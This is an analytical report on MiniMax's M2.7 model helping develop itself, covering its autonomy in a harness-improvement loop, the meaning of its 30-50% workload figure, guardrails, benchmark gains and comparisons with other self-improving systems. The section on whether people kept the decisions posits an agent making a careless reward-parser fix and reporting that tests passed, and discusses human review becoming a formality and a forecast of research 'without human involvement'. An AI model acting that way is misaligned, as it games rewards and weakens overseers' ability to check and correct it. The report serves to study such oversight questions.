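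M2.7 had much more authority in the 100-round loop. MiniMax gave it the task of improving a model's programming performance, and M2.7 made every decision in each round, including whether to keep a change. People still had to choose the harness and give M2.7 permission to edit it. Afterwards, someone had to decide whether the company's programmers should use the result, though MiniMax doesn't say what they decided.

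A wrong decision in that loop would have done fairly little harm, because harness changes are easy to undo. But after a wrong change to the reward in a reinforcement learning run, the team has to go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training. M2.7's freedom in the loop is therefore weak evidence that MiniMax would give it the same freedom over a training run.

In the competitions, M2.7 decided almost everything about the small models it trained. MiniMax chose the benchmark, limited the time and hardware, and set the rule for selecting the final model.

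As for the last row, MiniMax's accounts of M2.7 don't describe how the company decided to release the model or, later, its weights.

### What does 30% to 50% refer to?

MiniMax has given the agent's share of the work in three ways:

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| MiniMax's launch post, March | M2.7 "is capable of handling 30%-50% of the workflow" |
| MiniMax's statement in March, as CnTechPost reported it | About 30% to 50% of the workload "in certain research and development scenarios" |
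| *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, May | M2.7 absorbs 30% to 50% of "the daily iteration workload" |

The launch post gives the figure right after describing the RL team's routine, so "the workflow" most likely means that routine. "Certain scenarios" is vaguer and could cover other teams, or only the projects where the agent did well. "Daily iteration workload" is the narrowest of the three, since it seems to exclude work outside the daily cycle, such as choosing a research direction.

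In March MiniMax also wrote about what M2.7 was capable of doing, but in May it wrote about what M2.7 was actually doing. The numbers stayed the same, which would be a coincidence if MiniMax had measured both. It seems more likely that both versions come from one rough estimate.

News reports made the figure sound broader. The Decoder wrote that M2.7 covers 30% to 50% of "the entire workflow", and VentureBeat applied the figure to the model's own development. Raschka applied it only to the daily reinforcement learning work that follows once researchers have defined an experiment.

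These differences matter because a percentage depends on the total it is a share of. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 24 on daily iteration, such as preparing data, watching runs and fixing bugs, and 16 on reading, planning and meetings. If the agent does half of the daily iteration, it does 12 hours of work, or 30% of the week. If this happens in only a quarter of the team's projects, and all projects are equally large, the agent does 7.5% of the team's work.

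The agent's share of the work also depends on the unit, and MiniMax doesn't say whether it counted steps, hours, lines of code or something else. For example, an experiment might have ten steps that used to take 40 hours in total. If the agent takes over five short steps, such as launching jobs and collecting logs, which together used to take six hours, it does 50% of the work measured in steps but only 15% measured in hours.

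The agent may also do work that nobody did before. If researchers still spend 40 hours on a project and the agent adds 40 hours of watching the runs overnight, the agent does half the work. The researchers save no time, though they may get better results.

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that the company's "agent interns" support nearly 90% of employees in areas that include software development, recruitment and marketing. This figure counts employees, so it doesn't measure how much of the company's work the agents do. Someone who consults an agent once a week could count as much as someone who uses one all day.

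MiniMax doesn't explain the range of 30% to 50%. It could mean that the agent does 30% in some projects and 50% in others, that its share grew from 30% to 50% during development, or that the company is unsure of the true number.

### How much faster could this make the work?

Even if the figure is accurate, doing half the work doesn't make a team many times faster. Assume that the percentage refers to hours that people used to work, and that a project can't move faster than people get through their part. The speed-up is then

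speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + r)

Here p is the share of the original human time that the agent takes over, and r is the time people spend reviewing its work, as a share of that original time.

For a project that used to take 100 hours of human work, the results are as follows:

| Agent's share | Human hours, no review | Speed-up, no review | Human hours, 10 hours of review | Speed-up, 10 hours of review |
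|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 1.43 times | 80 | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times | 60 | 1.67 times |

If the agent's work takes people no time at all, the speed-up is at most 1.43 to 2 times. If review takes 10% of the original total time, the speed-up is 1.25 to 1.67 times. The gain disappears when reviewing the agent's work takes people as long as doing it themselves. This can happen in debugging, because a reviewer may have to read the same logs as the agent to be sure of a diagnosis.

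The speed-up could be even smaller if chips are the bottleneck. Suppose one round of an experiment takes two days of human work and three days of training. Halving the human work shortens the round from five days to four, a 1.25-times speed-up. With a fixed supply of chips, the team might not be able to use the day it saves.

On the other hand, an agent can shorten delays that aren't counted as work. If a run crashes at 2 a.m. on Saturday and the first researcher arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday, the chips sit idle for 55 hours. An agent that repairs the run within an hour saves at least 54 of those hours, even though the repair might have taken a person only 30 minutes. In a project with many such delays, the agent could more than double the project's speed while doing less than half the work.

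MiniMax says the arrangement speeds up experiments and delivers models faster, but gives no figure for either. It could measure the effect by comparing how many days similar experiments took, from first idea to usable result, with and without the agent. That would count the time taken up by review, idle chips and mistakes, which the agent's share of the workload doesn't show.

### A forecast of full autonomy

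In the launch post, MiniMax also predicts, without giving a date, that self-evolution will "gradually transition towards full autonomy". It expects AI to coordinate the construction of data, training, inference architecture, evaluation and other stages "without human involvement".

VentureBeat called this MiniMax's goal, although MiniMax described it as a belief about the future. VentureBeat's reading is reasonable because the next paragraph of the launch post begins "To this end" and introduces the competitions as a first test. MiniMax therefore seems to be working towards the future it predicts.

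M2.7's reported work covers only part of the forecast. The agent prepared data for experiments, debugged training runs and helped build evaluation sets. MiniMax doesn't report that M2.7 designed an inference architecture, the system that runs a finished model for its users. The central part of the forecast was coordinating all these stages without people, which M2.7 didn't do. It did run a whole project alone in the competitions, but that project was much smaller and someone else had set the goal.

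The forecast is also unclear about who would choose the goals. The stages MiniMax names are all parts of building a model, so a system could carry them out alone while people still decided what the model should be good at and whether to release it. But the "other stages" in the forecast might include those decisions.

MiniMax doesn't repeat the prediction in the technical report's section on self-evolution or in the report's conclusion, but it does describe M2.7's work as removing one of the most expensive "human-in-the-loop bottlenecks" in developing frontier models. A person who has to approve each step is such a bottleneck, though they may also be the only one who would notice a mistake.

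In its annual report, MiniMax expects AI for coding to go from a tool to a "colleague-level partner" over the coming year. This is a more modest prediction, since colleagues still review one another's work. MiniMax calls its agents "interns" internally, which suggests closer supervision, but it doesn't describe how employees supervise them.

### Guardrails and safety commitments

MiniMax hasn't explained what the research harness's guardrails do. Beyond the guidance and reviews described above, the company doesn't say which systems the agent could change without permission, who could stop it, or whether anyone kept a complete record of its actions.

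The technical report mentions one safeguard against reward hacking. When MiniMax trains its models for role-play, it monitors their entropy, a measure of how varied their output is. A sudden drop can be a sign that a model is repeating a formula that scores well. Monitoring entropy wouldn't reveal whether a research agent had made a bad change to the training code.

The annual report describes a general risk management system with three lines of defence. Business teams identify risks, manage them day to day and report anything unusual. The legal team designs and coordinates the system, and internal auditors independently check whether it works. Employees can report concerns anonymously, and the company forbids retaliation against those who do so in good faith.

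MiniMax doesn't say whether this system covers the research agent. If it does, the RL team would probably be the first line of defence. The team's members understand the agent best, but they also benefit most from letting the agent work quickly. The lawyers and auditors would be more independent, though they would need technical help to judge a change to a reward function.

The same document lists 24 issues that MiniMax considers material to its business. Neither AI safety nor automated research has its own entry, but broader entries such as "Product Responsibility" and "R&D Innovation" could include them. The document covers 2025, which may be before much of the agent's work took place.

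MLex (2025) reported in February 2025 that MiniMax was joining the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement that 16 companies first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies that sign agree to publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess their models' risks and when they might decide not to deploy a model. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit with South Korea, says the companies also promised accountable governance and agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks.

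Internal versions of M2.7 were changing code and launching experiments before the public could use the model, so a safety check just before release would have come too late for that work. MiniMax does not appear to have published a safety framework, and it doesn't discuss the risks of automating AI research in its accounts of M2.7.

Even a simple framework could be useful here. It could list the changes that always need a person's approval, such as edits to the reward or the agent's own guardrails, and specify what the company would have to observe before giving the agent a larger share of the work.

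### Did people keep the decisions that count?

One way to read MiniMax's account is that people delegated the labour but kept control. Researchers decided what to investigate, led the planning and judged the results before the next major iteration. The agent mostly did work that others could check, for example by seeing whether a repaired run started or crashed again, or whether a job finished sooner.

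This reading fits the published description well, but it assumes that the important decisions are the ones MiniMax calls major. Some small changes matter a great deal, such as MiniMax's adjustment of a tiny optimizer constant for M1, and the company credits the agent with "subtle yet key changes" of its own. An agent that chooses such settings has real influence over a model, even if researchers make every major decision.

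The other reading is that human review may gradually become a formality. A researcher who reviews an experiment often relies on the agent's report, its choice of graphs and its explanation of what went wrong. If the agent had made the careless repair to the parser, which gives full marks for unreadable lines, it could truthfully have reported that the reward had recovered and all the tests had passed. To find the mistake, the researcher would have to open some trajectories and compare them with their scores, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

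The more of the work an agent does, the more tempting it is for a company in a hurry to skip checking it. Suppose that checking a piece of work properly takes a fifth as long as doing it. In a 100-hour project, an agent that does half the work leaves people with 50 hours of their own work and 10 hours of checking. Skipping the checks would raise the speed-up from about 1.67 to 2 times. An agent that does 90% of the work leaves them with 10 hours of their own work and 18 hours of checking, and skipping the checks would raise the speed-up from about 3.6 to 10 times.

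People may also become worse at checking the agent's work. Researchers learn to recognize faulty runs partly by debugging many of them, so new team members who never do this may find it harder to tell when the agent's explanation is wrong.

There is no evidence that review at MiniMax had become a formality by the time it released M2.7. If the estimate that the agent did 30% to 50% of the work is right, people were still doing at least half and would have known the experiments well. The concern applies more to the future MiniMax predicts, in which the agent's share keeps growing.

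MiniMax could test how well its reviews work by hiding 20 deliberate faults among 200 merge requests, without telling the reviewers which ones. If they found 18, the reviews would be working, but if they found only four, people would be approving changes without really controlling them. Repeating the test as the agent took on more work would show whether the reviews were getting worse. The approval rate is a weaker measure because it could be high either when the agent's changes were good or when nobody read them carefully.

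## Did the process make M2.7 better, and did it continue in later models?

M2.7 scored higher than M2.5 on almost every benchmark MiniMax reported, but MiniMax has not published anything that shows how much of the gain came from self-evolution. New training data explains the largest gains more directly. The practice continued, since MiniMax says early versions of M4 helped develop the final one.

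### Where M2.7 improved

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* compares the two models on 23 benchmarks, and M2.7 did better on 22 of them. The size of the gain varied widely:

| Benchmark | What it tests | M2.5 | M2.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing real software projects | 55.4 | 56.2 | +0.8 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure information on the web | 76.3 | 77.8 | +1.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work at the command line | 51.7 | 57.0 | +5.3 |
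| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 19.0 | 28.0 | +9.0 |
| NL2Repo | Writing a whole software project from a description | 26.6 | 39.8 | +13.2 |
| GDPval-AA | Office tasks from many occupations | 35.0 | 50.0 | +15.0 |
| Finance Modeling Pro | Building financial models in Excel | 33.8 | 57.0 | +23.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 85.2 | 81.8 | −3.4 |

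The gain on SWE-bench Pro is small enough to be due to chance, even though MiniMax averaged four trials. The biggest gains in the table are much too large to be due to chance.

MiniMax reports the MMLU-Pro score without commenting on the fall. M2.7 gained nine points on Humanity's Last Exam, which also tests knowledge, so it didn't become worse at academic questions in general. The fall may have happened because training a model heavily on agent work can slightly weaken its other abilities.

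Seven of the 23 benchmarks are MiniMax's own, including NL2Repo and Finance Modeling Pro. M2.7 gained an average of 11.2 points on those seven and 5.4 on the other 16. Several of the seven cover spreadsheets and complete software projects, areas where MiniMax had worked hard to improve the model. A company tends to test what it has trained for. That doesn't necessarily make the tests unfair, but these scores probably make the model as a whole look better than it is.

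### Self-evolution or new data?

MiniMax attributes the gains to both self-evolution and its data pipeline. In the introduction to the technical report, it writes that improvements on agent benchmarks from M2 to M2.7 "already reflect" self-evolution. In the results, it writes that "the size of the gain tracks the data-pipeline investments". When it explains a particular score, it usually points to data or training methods. For example, it attributes the jump on NL2Repo to new data about complete software projects. Raschka also calls the pipeline for software tasks "a large part of the model recipe".

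Some of MiniMax's finance training data is close to what the Finance Modeling Pro benchmark tests. To make spreadsheet exercises, MiniMax has an agent perform a series of operations on a real workbook and record what happens. It then takes an answer from the recording and writes a question to fit. For example, if the agent added up the sales of three branches, the total becomes the answer to a question about their combined sales. Some of the exercises cover financial models for private equity, venture capital and company mergers. A model trained on them would probably improve on Finance Modeling Pro whether a person or an AI managed the training run.

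The 15-point gain on GDPval-AA is better evidence than a gain on one of MiniMax's own benchmarks, because Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does the scoring. However, the tasks come from GDPval, a public set of office tasks from OpenAI, and MiniMax also used GDPval tasks as the starting point for its office training data. MiniMax doesn't say whether it kept the tasks it trained on separate from those in the test. If it didn't keep them separate, some of the gain may come from familiarity with the tasks.

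The previous step in the series provides a rough check. If M2.7's part in its own development made a large difference, the gains from M2.5 to M2.7 might stand out from the gains from M2 to M2.5. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives enough numbers to compare the two steps on seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gain from M2 to M2.5 | Gain from M2.5 to M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 32.3 | 1.5 |
| Toolathlon (using many different tools) | 19.5 | 8.0 |
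| MLE Bench Lite | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| Wide Search (broad web research) | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning about long documents) | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| GDPval-AA | 1.0 | 15.0 |

The earlier step brought the larger gain on four benchmarks and the later step on three. Test conditions may explain part of the BrowseComp jump. MiniMax measured M2.5 "with context management", which here means clearing old material when the text gets too long. M2's score comes from a different source and may have been measured without it. Without BrowseComp, the average gain was 8.5 points in the earlier step and 9.1 in the later one.

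These numbers show no obvious change when self-evolution began in earnest. But they don't rule out an effect, because the later step took much less time and improvements may get harder as scores rise.

The two explanations also overlap. The research agent's harness connects to MiniMax's data pipelines, so the agent may have helped produce or repair some of the new data. If it did, any gain from better data would be partly due to self-evolution.

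### An experiment that could separate them

MiniMax has published careful comparisons for other decisions. To choose between many small experts and fewer large ones, it trained two small models, each with 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them used per token, on 500 billion tokens. The model with 32 experts scored 29.7 on HumanEval, a programming test, and the model with 128 smaller experts scored 32.5. Since MiniMax kept the rest the same, it could reasonably attribute the improvement to the smaller experts.

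A similar experiment for self-evolution would start from one checkpoint of M2.5 and train four models. Two would use the old data and two the new. In each pair, one model would train with the changes the research agent had made to code and settings, and the other without them. Here are some invented scores on a finance benchmark:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Without the agent's changes | 34 | 52 |
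| With the agent's changes | 36 | 57 |

With these numbers, the new data alone adds 18 points, the agent's changes alone add 2, and both together add 23. The agent's changes add 5 points with the new data but only 2 with the old, because they help more when the model has better data to learn from. To measure these effects, MiniMax would have to train each version several times, since two runs with the same settings can end with different scores. It would also need a record of which parts of the new data the agent had worked on.

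Even this would measure the value of the agent's changes, which isn't quite the value of having the agent, since engineers might have made some of the same changes without it. Suppose the agent fixes a scoring bug that would have ruined the run. Without the fix, the score might be 20 points lower, but an engineer would probably have noticed and fixed the bug a few days later. The agent would then have saved a few days of work, but the final model might be no better.

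To measure that, MiniMax could randomly assign 20 of 40 ideas for experiments to researchers who work with the agent and the other 20 to researchers who work without it. Both groups would get the same number of chips and the same deadline. The company could then count how many ideas in each group led to an improvement that held up on new tasks. Without random assignment, researchers would tend to give the agent the projects that suit it. The test could use small models, as in the comparison of experts, so it wouldn't have to delay a release.

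MiniMax hasn't published an experiment of either kind.

### What outside tests found

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into a single score, its Intelligence Index. VentureBeat reported that M2.7 scored 50 on it, eight points more than M2.5 had about a month earlier, and ranked eighth among all models. The result supports MiniMax's claim that M2.7 was a better model overall.

M2.7 improved even more on AA-Omniscience, a test from the same company that measures factual recall and whether a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining to answer counts as zero. Scores range from −100 to 100. M2.5 scored −40 and M2.7 scored +1.

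VentureBeat also gives M2.7's hallucination rate as 34%, compared with 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. The two scores imply that M2.7 answered about 26% of the questions correctly and 25% wrongly, and declined the other 49%.

A model can therefore do much better on this test without learning any new facts. If M2.5 had also answered 26% correctly but guessed wrongly on 66%, it would have scored exactly −40. It could then have reached M2.7's level just by learning to decline most of the questions it was guessing at. VentureBeat doesn't give M2.5's hallucination rate, so M2.7 may have improved through both better knowledge and more caution.

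However, VentureBeat reported that M2.7 ranked 19th on BridgeBench, while M2.5 ranked 12th. The startup BridgeMind designed this benchmark for "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes it. If both ranks come from the same list, M2.5 did better than M2.7 on these tasks. If they come from different lists, M2.7 may have ranked lower because stronger competitors had arrived.

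All of these tests measure the finished model, not the process that produced it, so M2.7 would have received the same scores if people had made the same changes by hand.

### Did development speed up?

Better models are only one possible benefit. MiniMax also credits the research agent with faster delivery of models, but the release dates give a mixed picture:

| Model | Release date | Time since the previous model listed | Total parameters |
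|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | October 2025 | | 230 billion |
| M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | About 15 weeks | 230 billion |
| M2.7 | 18 March 2026 | 5 weeks | 230 billion |
| M3 | 1 June 2026 | 11 weeks | 428 billion |
| M4 | 3 December 2026 | 26 weeks | 2.74 trillion |

MiniMax also released M2.1 between M2 and M2.5, so the first gap looks longer than it was. The five weeks between M2.5 and M2.7 are still the shortest gap in the table, and M2.7 improved on M2.5 about as much as M2.5 had improved on M2 in 15 weeks. One would expect this if the research agent had sped up the work.

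M2.5 and M2.7 both came from further post-training of the M2 design, while M3 and M4 were much larger models with new architectures. The longer gaps between releases after M2.7 therefore don't show that the agent had stopped helping.

The release dates also don't show how much of the work overlapped. According to Yan Junjie, one of MiniMax's founders, the design of M4 began about a year before its release, before M2.5, M2.7 or M3 had come out. The 26 weeks between M3 and M4 therefore cover only about half of M4's development. Work on M2.7 may also have begun well before M2.5 came out. A company can also delay the release of a finished model or rush one out to match a competitor.

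### M3 changed the architecture

MiniMax titled the M2.7 launch post *Early Echoes of Self-Evolution*. For M3, it chose a title about strong coding, a million-token context, and the ability to work with images and video as well as text, and self-evolution was no longer the main selling point.

The long context came from a change to *attention*, the part of a model that determines which earlier tokens matter for the next one. M2.7 compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation when a text is long. M3 first picks out the blocks of text that seem relevant and compares the token only with those. MiniMax says that, with a million tokens of context, M3 needs a twentieth of the computation per token that its predecessor did. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the paper that accompanied M3, describes this method.

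This was a change of direction. When MiniMax designed M2, it tried several kinds of attention that need less compute and found none that reliably matched full attention. In one test at 128,000 tokens, a model using one such method scored 72, compared with 90 for full attention. MiniMax doesn't say whether a model helped find the new method.

M3 also trained with a simulated user that explains requirements, discusses solutions and changes tasks mid-session. In March, Skyler Miao had said publicly that a more complex user simulator was the next step after M2.7, so this part of M3 followed a plan that people at MiniMax already had.

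M2.7 may well have worked on experiments for M3, since it was the company's newest model that spring. If it did, its help didn't make M3 a clear success. M3 scored 59.0% on SWE-bench Pro in MiniMax's own tests, a little above M2.7's 56.2%, but Yan later treated M3 as a setback. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* calls it "below average in intelligence" and gives it 19 on the Intelligence Index.

M3's score of 19 can't be compared with M2.7's 50, because Artificial Analysis has changed its index since March. An online catalogue of models, labindex, lists M3 at 44 on an earlier version of the index, 25 points higher with the same weights. For the same reason, M4's score of 47 in December doesn't mean that it is weaker than M2.7.

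IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that M4 scored 28 points more than M3 on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, tying with Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a newer test of command-line work, M3 scored 2% and M4 scored 56%.

### How Yan Junjie explains M4

Yan described the recovery at an event for MiniMax's partners on 6 December 2026, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) covered in *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026). He attributed the turning point to a change in the company's focus rather than a sudden breakthrough in any one technology. Only one department had been working on language models when MiniMax developed M3. Afterwards, the whole company reorganized around them and worked on nothing else for five months.

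MiniMax had also rebuilt nearly 80% of its infrastructure over the past year, including its computer clusters, storage, and the sandboxes where agents practise. Yan said this was necessary because the company lacked computing power and good data, and its architecture and systems weren't mature enough. He said M4 was probably the best model in China but might deserve only 50 points by MiniMax's own standards.

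Yan therefore gives most of the credit to people and how they were organized, followed by infrastructure and the efficient use of scarce chips. In Phoenix's account, he doesn't name self-evolution as a cause. He does describe a cycle that speeds up progress, but it depends on human experts. He thinks specialists should help revise the model itself, whereas before they might only have supplied data or written a test.

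A founder's speech to business partners isn't a neutral analysis, and a story about a company pulling together suits the occasion. But MiniMax had promoted self-evolution heavily in March, so it had strong reason to mention it if it believed self-evolution had rescued M4.

The company's technical accounts emphasize architecture and training more. MiniMax says M4's new attention method needs only a quarter as much memory for each token of context, which helps the model run on Chinese chips with limited memory. The company used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pretraining compute for reinforcement learning. It trained specialist models in 28 areas and combined their abilities in one model. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning as the "core engine" behind M4's gains.

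If M3 suffered because most of the company's staff were working on other projects, a research agent that repairs training runs was unlikely to make up for their absence.

### How much did M4 help to build itself?

MiniMax reported that early versions of M4 were deeply involved in M4's post-training, helping to build data, improve reinforcement learning and infrastructure, and monitor training runs. 凤凰网科技 reported that about 15% of the computing power for post-training research and development went into using these models to improve themselves and their successors.

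This figure measures computing power, while MiniMax's 30% to 50% for M2.7 is an estimate of the agent's share of the work. A company can measure computing power fairly precisely, but that doesn't show how useful the agent's work was. An agent could find a serious bug by reading a few pages of logs, or use thousands of chips on an experiment that produces nothing useful.

It's also unclear what the 15% includes. It might cover only the computing power used to run the models while they read, planned and wrote code. That would be a surprisingly large share, because reading a log takes far less computation than training a model with trillions of parameters. The figure would be less surprising if it also included the experiments the models launched.

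The data work may have had the most direct effect on M4's weights. 雷峰网's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, an article about M4's technical report, describes a system called MSynth that produces tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task has a goal, an environment to work in, and a program that checks the result. One role writes the task, another tries to solve it independently, and a third reviews the outcome. The reviewer looks for checks that accept bad work or reject good work, and for loopholes a model could exploit to earn reward.

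MSynth can also turn failures into new tasks. If M4 often loses track of a file while reorganizing a project, the system can produce more exercises of that kind. M2.7 also studied failures in the 100-round loop, but it responded by changing the harness, whereas MSynth's exercises can lead to changes in the model's weights. The article doesn't name the models that fill the three roles, though early versions of M4 would be obvious candidates.

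Some of the changes to M4's training were as small as those in the M1 example. MiniMax again adjusted what appears to be the tiny constant in AdamW, this time to keep very small gradients from adding up and slowly shifting the weights. 雷峰网 credits the team with this change, but MiniMax's accounts since M2.7 have left out details such as whether a team member or an early version of M4 suggested it.

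MiniMax lists recursive self-improvement (RSI) among the areas in which M4 leads other Chinese and open models. A good score on an RSI test would suggest that M4 is a capable research agent, but it wouldn't show how much earlier versions contributed to M4.

Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, said in December that the company had found a way to scale up reinforcement learning further for M4.1, the next model, which is already in development. MiniMax plans to raise the compute for reinforcement learning from a fifth of the compute used for pretraining to half. A research agent would then have more and longer runs to look after, and an error it missed would waste more compute.

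## Was M2.7's part in its own development unusual?

M2.7 was not the first AI model to help develop itself. Other developers had described an agent that rewrote its own harness, models that sped up the training of their successors, and a model that helped debug its own training run. MiniMax was more unusual in how much it published about the process and in releasing the model's weights.

MiniMax claimed less than some news coverage suggested. It called M2.7 "our first model" to take a deep part in its own evolution, which means only the first from MiniMax. CnTechPost wrote that M2.7 showcased a self-evolution path for AI models "for the first time", which many readers would take to mean the first by any company. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had recently made similar claims.

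MiniMax's claim that M2.7 was "our first" model to take part "deeply" in its own development depends on the word "deeply", because earlier models in the series had already done routine debugging. MiniMax's launch post also says the research workflow lets "the M2-series models" self-evolve.

### Earlier work on harnesses

The closest precedent for the 100-round loop is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The Japanese company Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia published it in May 2025, ten months before M2.7.

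The name refers to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. According to The Decoder, it would change its own code only when it had a formal proof that the change would help. Such a proof is hard to find for a feature like loop detection, because the benefit depends on how a language model reacts. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests each new version and favours those that score well.

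In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. The agent revises its own code, for example to add a better tool for editing files, and the new version attempts a set of programming tasks. If the new version still works, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping a weaker version can lead to a better one later. Suppose one version passes 30% of the tasks, and its successor passes only 28% because its new editing tool has a bug. A loop that keeps only improvements, as M2.7's may have done, would discard the tool. The Darwin Gödel Machine can return to the weaker version later, fix the bug and score above 30%.

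The researchers set the goal of doing better on programming benchmarks, and software selected which versions to keep. The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. Picking the best of many scores can overstate the gain here too, but unlike MiniMax, the researchers named the benchmarks and gave the scores before and after.

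The weights of the Darwin Gödel Machine's underlying language model stayed fixed, as in M2.7's loop. The system was closer to self-improvement in one respect, because each new version could make the next round of changes. MiniMax doesn't say whether M2.7 worked inside the harness it was revising or changed it from outside.

### Earlier work on training

For M2.7's work on training experiments, the relevant precedents are Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

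AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 14 May 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to improve programs. According to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, a user supplies a question, a suggested solution and the criteria for a good one. Gemini proposes hundreds or thousands of changes, an evaluator program scores them, and Gemini bases new proposals on the best ones.

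DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a *kernel*, a small program that performs one common calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the tables into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 4% to 5% of the training time.

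Gemini models therefore helped train other Gemini models ten months before MiniMax announced M2.7, but their work was narrower than M2.7's. A faster way to multiply should give almost the same answers, so it saves time without changing what the model learns. If M2.7 fixed a faulty reward, it would change what the model learned. AlphaEvolve also needs a goal that a program can score, whereas someone debugging a failed run may not know at first what to measure.

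People chose AlphaEvolve's targets. Alexander Novikov, a DeepMind researcher, told VentureBeat that the team looks for "critical pieces that can be accelerated" and would have a large impact. People also checked at least some of the results. When AlphaEvolve proposed a change to a TPU, Google's own AI chip, the chip's designers confirmed the change was correct before including it in an upcoming design.

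GPT-5.3-Codex is a closer match. OpenAI released this programming model on 5 February 2026, six weeks before M2.7, and announced it in similar words. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself".

OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later ones. Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns in it and propose fixes. Codex also built applications that helped them see how the new model behaved differently from earlier models. Engineers used it to adapt the harness and to find bugs in how it presented text to the model. During the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell.

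This covers much of what MiniMax later reported. OpenAI specifies that Codex helped debug "the training run for this release", which links the work directly to the weights customers used. But MiniMax does not make clear whether M2.7 worked on its own main training run or only on separate experiments.

In OpenAI's examples, a person usually starts the task. One researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex did per user instruction. The model devised simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, signs of progress, and positive and negative replies, then ran them on all the session logs and wrote a report. M2.7 had more freedom than this in its 100-round loop, though the Darwin Gödel Machine had already run a similar loop without people approving each change.

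OpenAI describes a "powerful acceleration" of its teams' work but gives no figure for it. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex. As with M2.7's gains over M2.5, the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the model's help with its own development.

### The four cases compared

| | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine | GPT-5.3-Codex | M2.7 |
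|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Training code | The agent's own harness | The harness and work on the training run | A coding harness, and the code and settings of training experiments |
| Who chose the goal? | DeepMind's researchers | The researchers | OpenAI's staff | MiniMax's staff |
| Who accepted the change? | A program scored the options, and engineers checked at least the chip design | Software | Unclear | M2.7 in the 100-round loop, but unclear for training code |
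| How did the developer measure the gain? | Kernel speed and training time | Scores on two public benchmarks | No figure for the speed-up | A 30% gain on internal tests for the harness, and no figure for the effect on training |

People set the goal in every case, and none of the four systems directly edited its own weights. SEAL, the system from the first section that writes its own training data, came closer.

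M2.7 combined more kinds of work than AlphaEvolve or the Darwin Gödel Machine, but GPT-5.3-Codex had already combined work on a harness with work on training. AlphaEvolve has the clearest evidence of a benefit to training because DeepMind measured the time saved, though the benefit was small.

These dates show only who reported such work first. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public information on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. A company could have used its models this way for months without announcing it. The public record shows that M2.7 wasn't the first model used this way, but not which model was.

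### Why Anthropic's percentages aren't comparable

Anthropic has since published figures that look similar to MiniMax's estimate that M2.7 could handle 30% to 50% of the RL team's workflow. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

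Anthropic and MiniMax were probably measuring different things. Anthropic's figure for February was under 1%, and MiniMax's for March was at least 30%. If both measured the same thing, MiniMax would have automated a share of its research more than 30 times as large as Anthropic's a month earlier. That is unlikely, because Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had by then, won more medals than M2.7 in MiniMax's own machine-learning tests.

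Anthropic's 26% refers to work that Claude *led*, under human supervision, across the company's AI research and development, while MiniMax's figure covers work that M2.7 could *handle*, most likely within one team's routine. An agent can handle many steps of a project that a person leads. Anthropic based its figure on ratings from its own models, and MiniMax hasn't explained how it arrived at its range.

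The 90% figure depends on what counts as code. The Decoder, covering an earlier Anthropic report, put Claude's share at over 80% of production code, or over 90% with scripts (short programs often written for a single task) included. The figure also covers only code, while research includes choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

One team could truthfully report three very different percentages for the agent's share of the same month's work. For example, the team might have ten projects with ten steps each. The agent writes 9,000 of the 10,000 lines of code and carries out four steps in every project. It also leads one project from start to finish, directing the people who do the other six steps, while people lead the other nine projects. The agent has then written 90% of the code, carried out 40% of the steps and led 10% of the projects.

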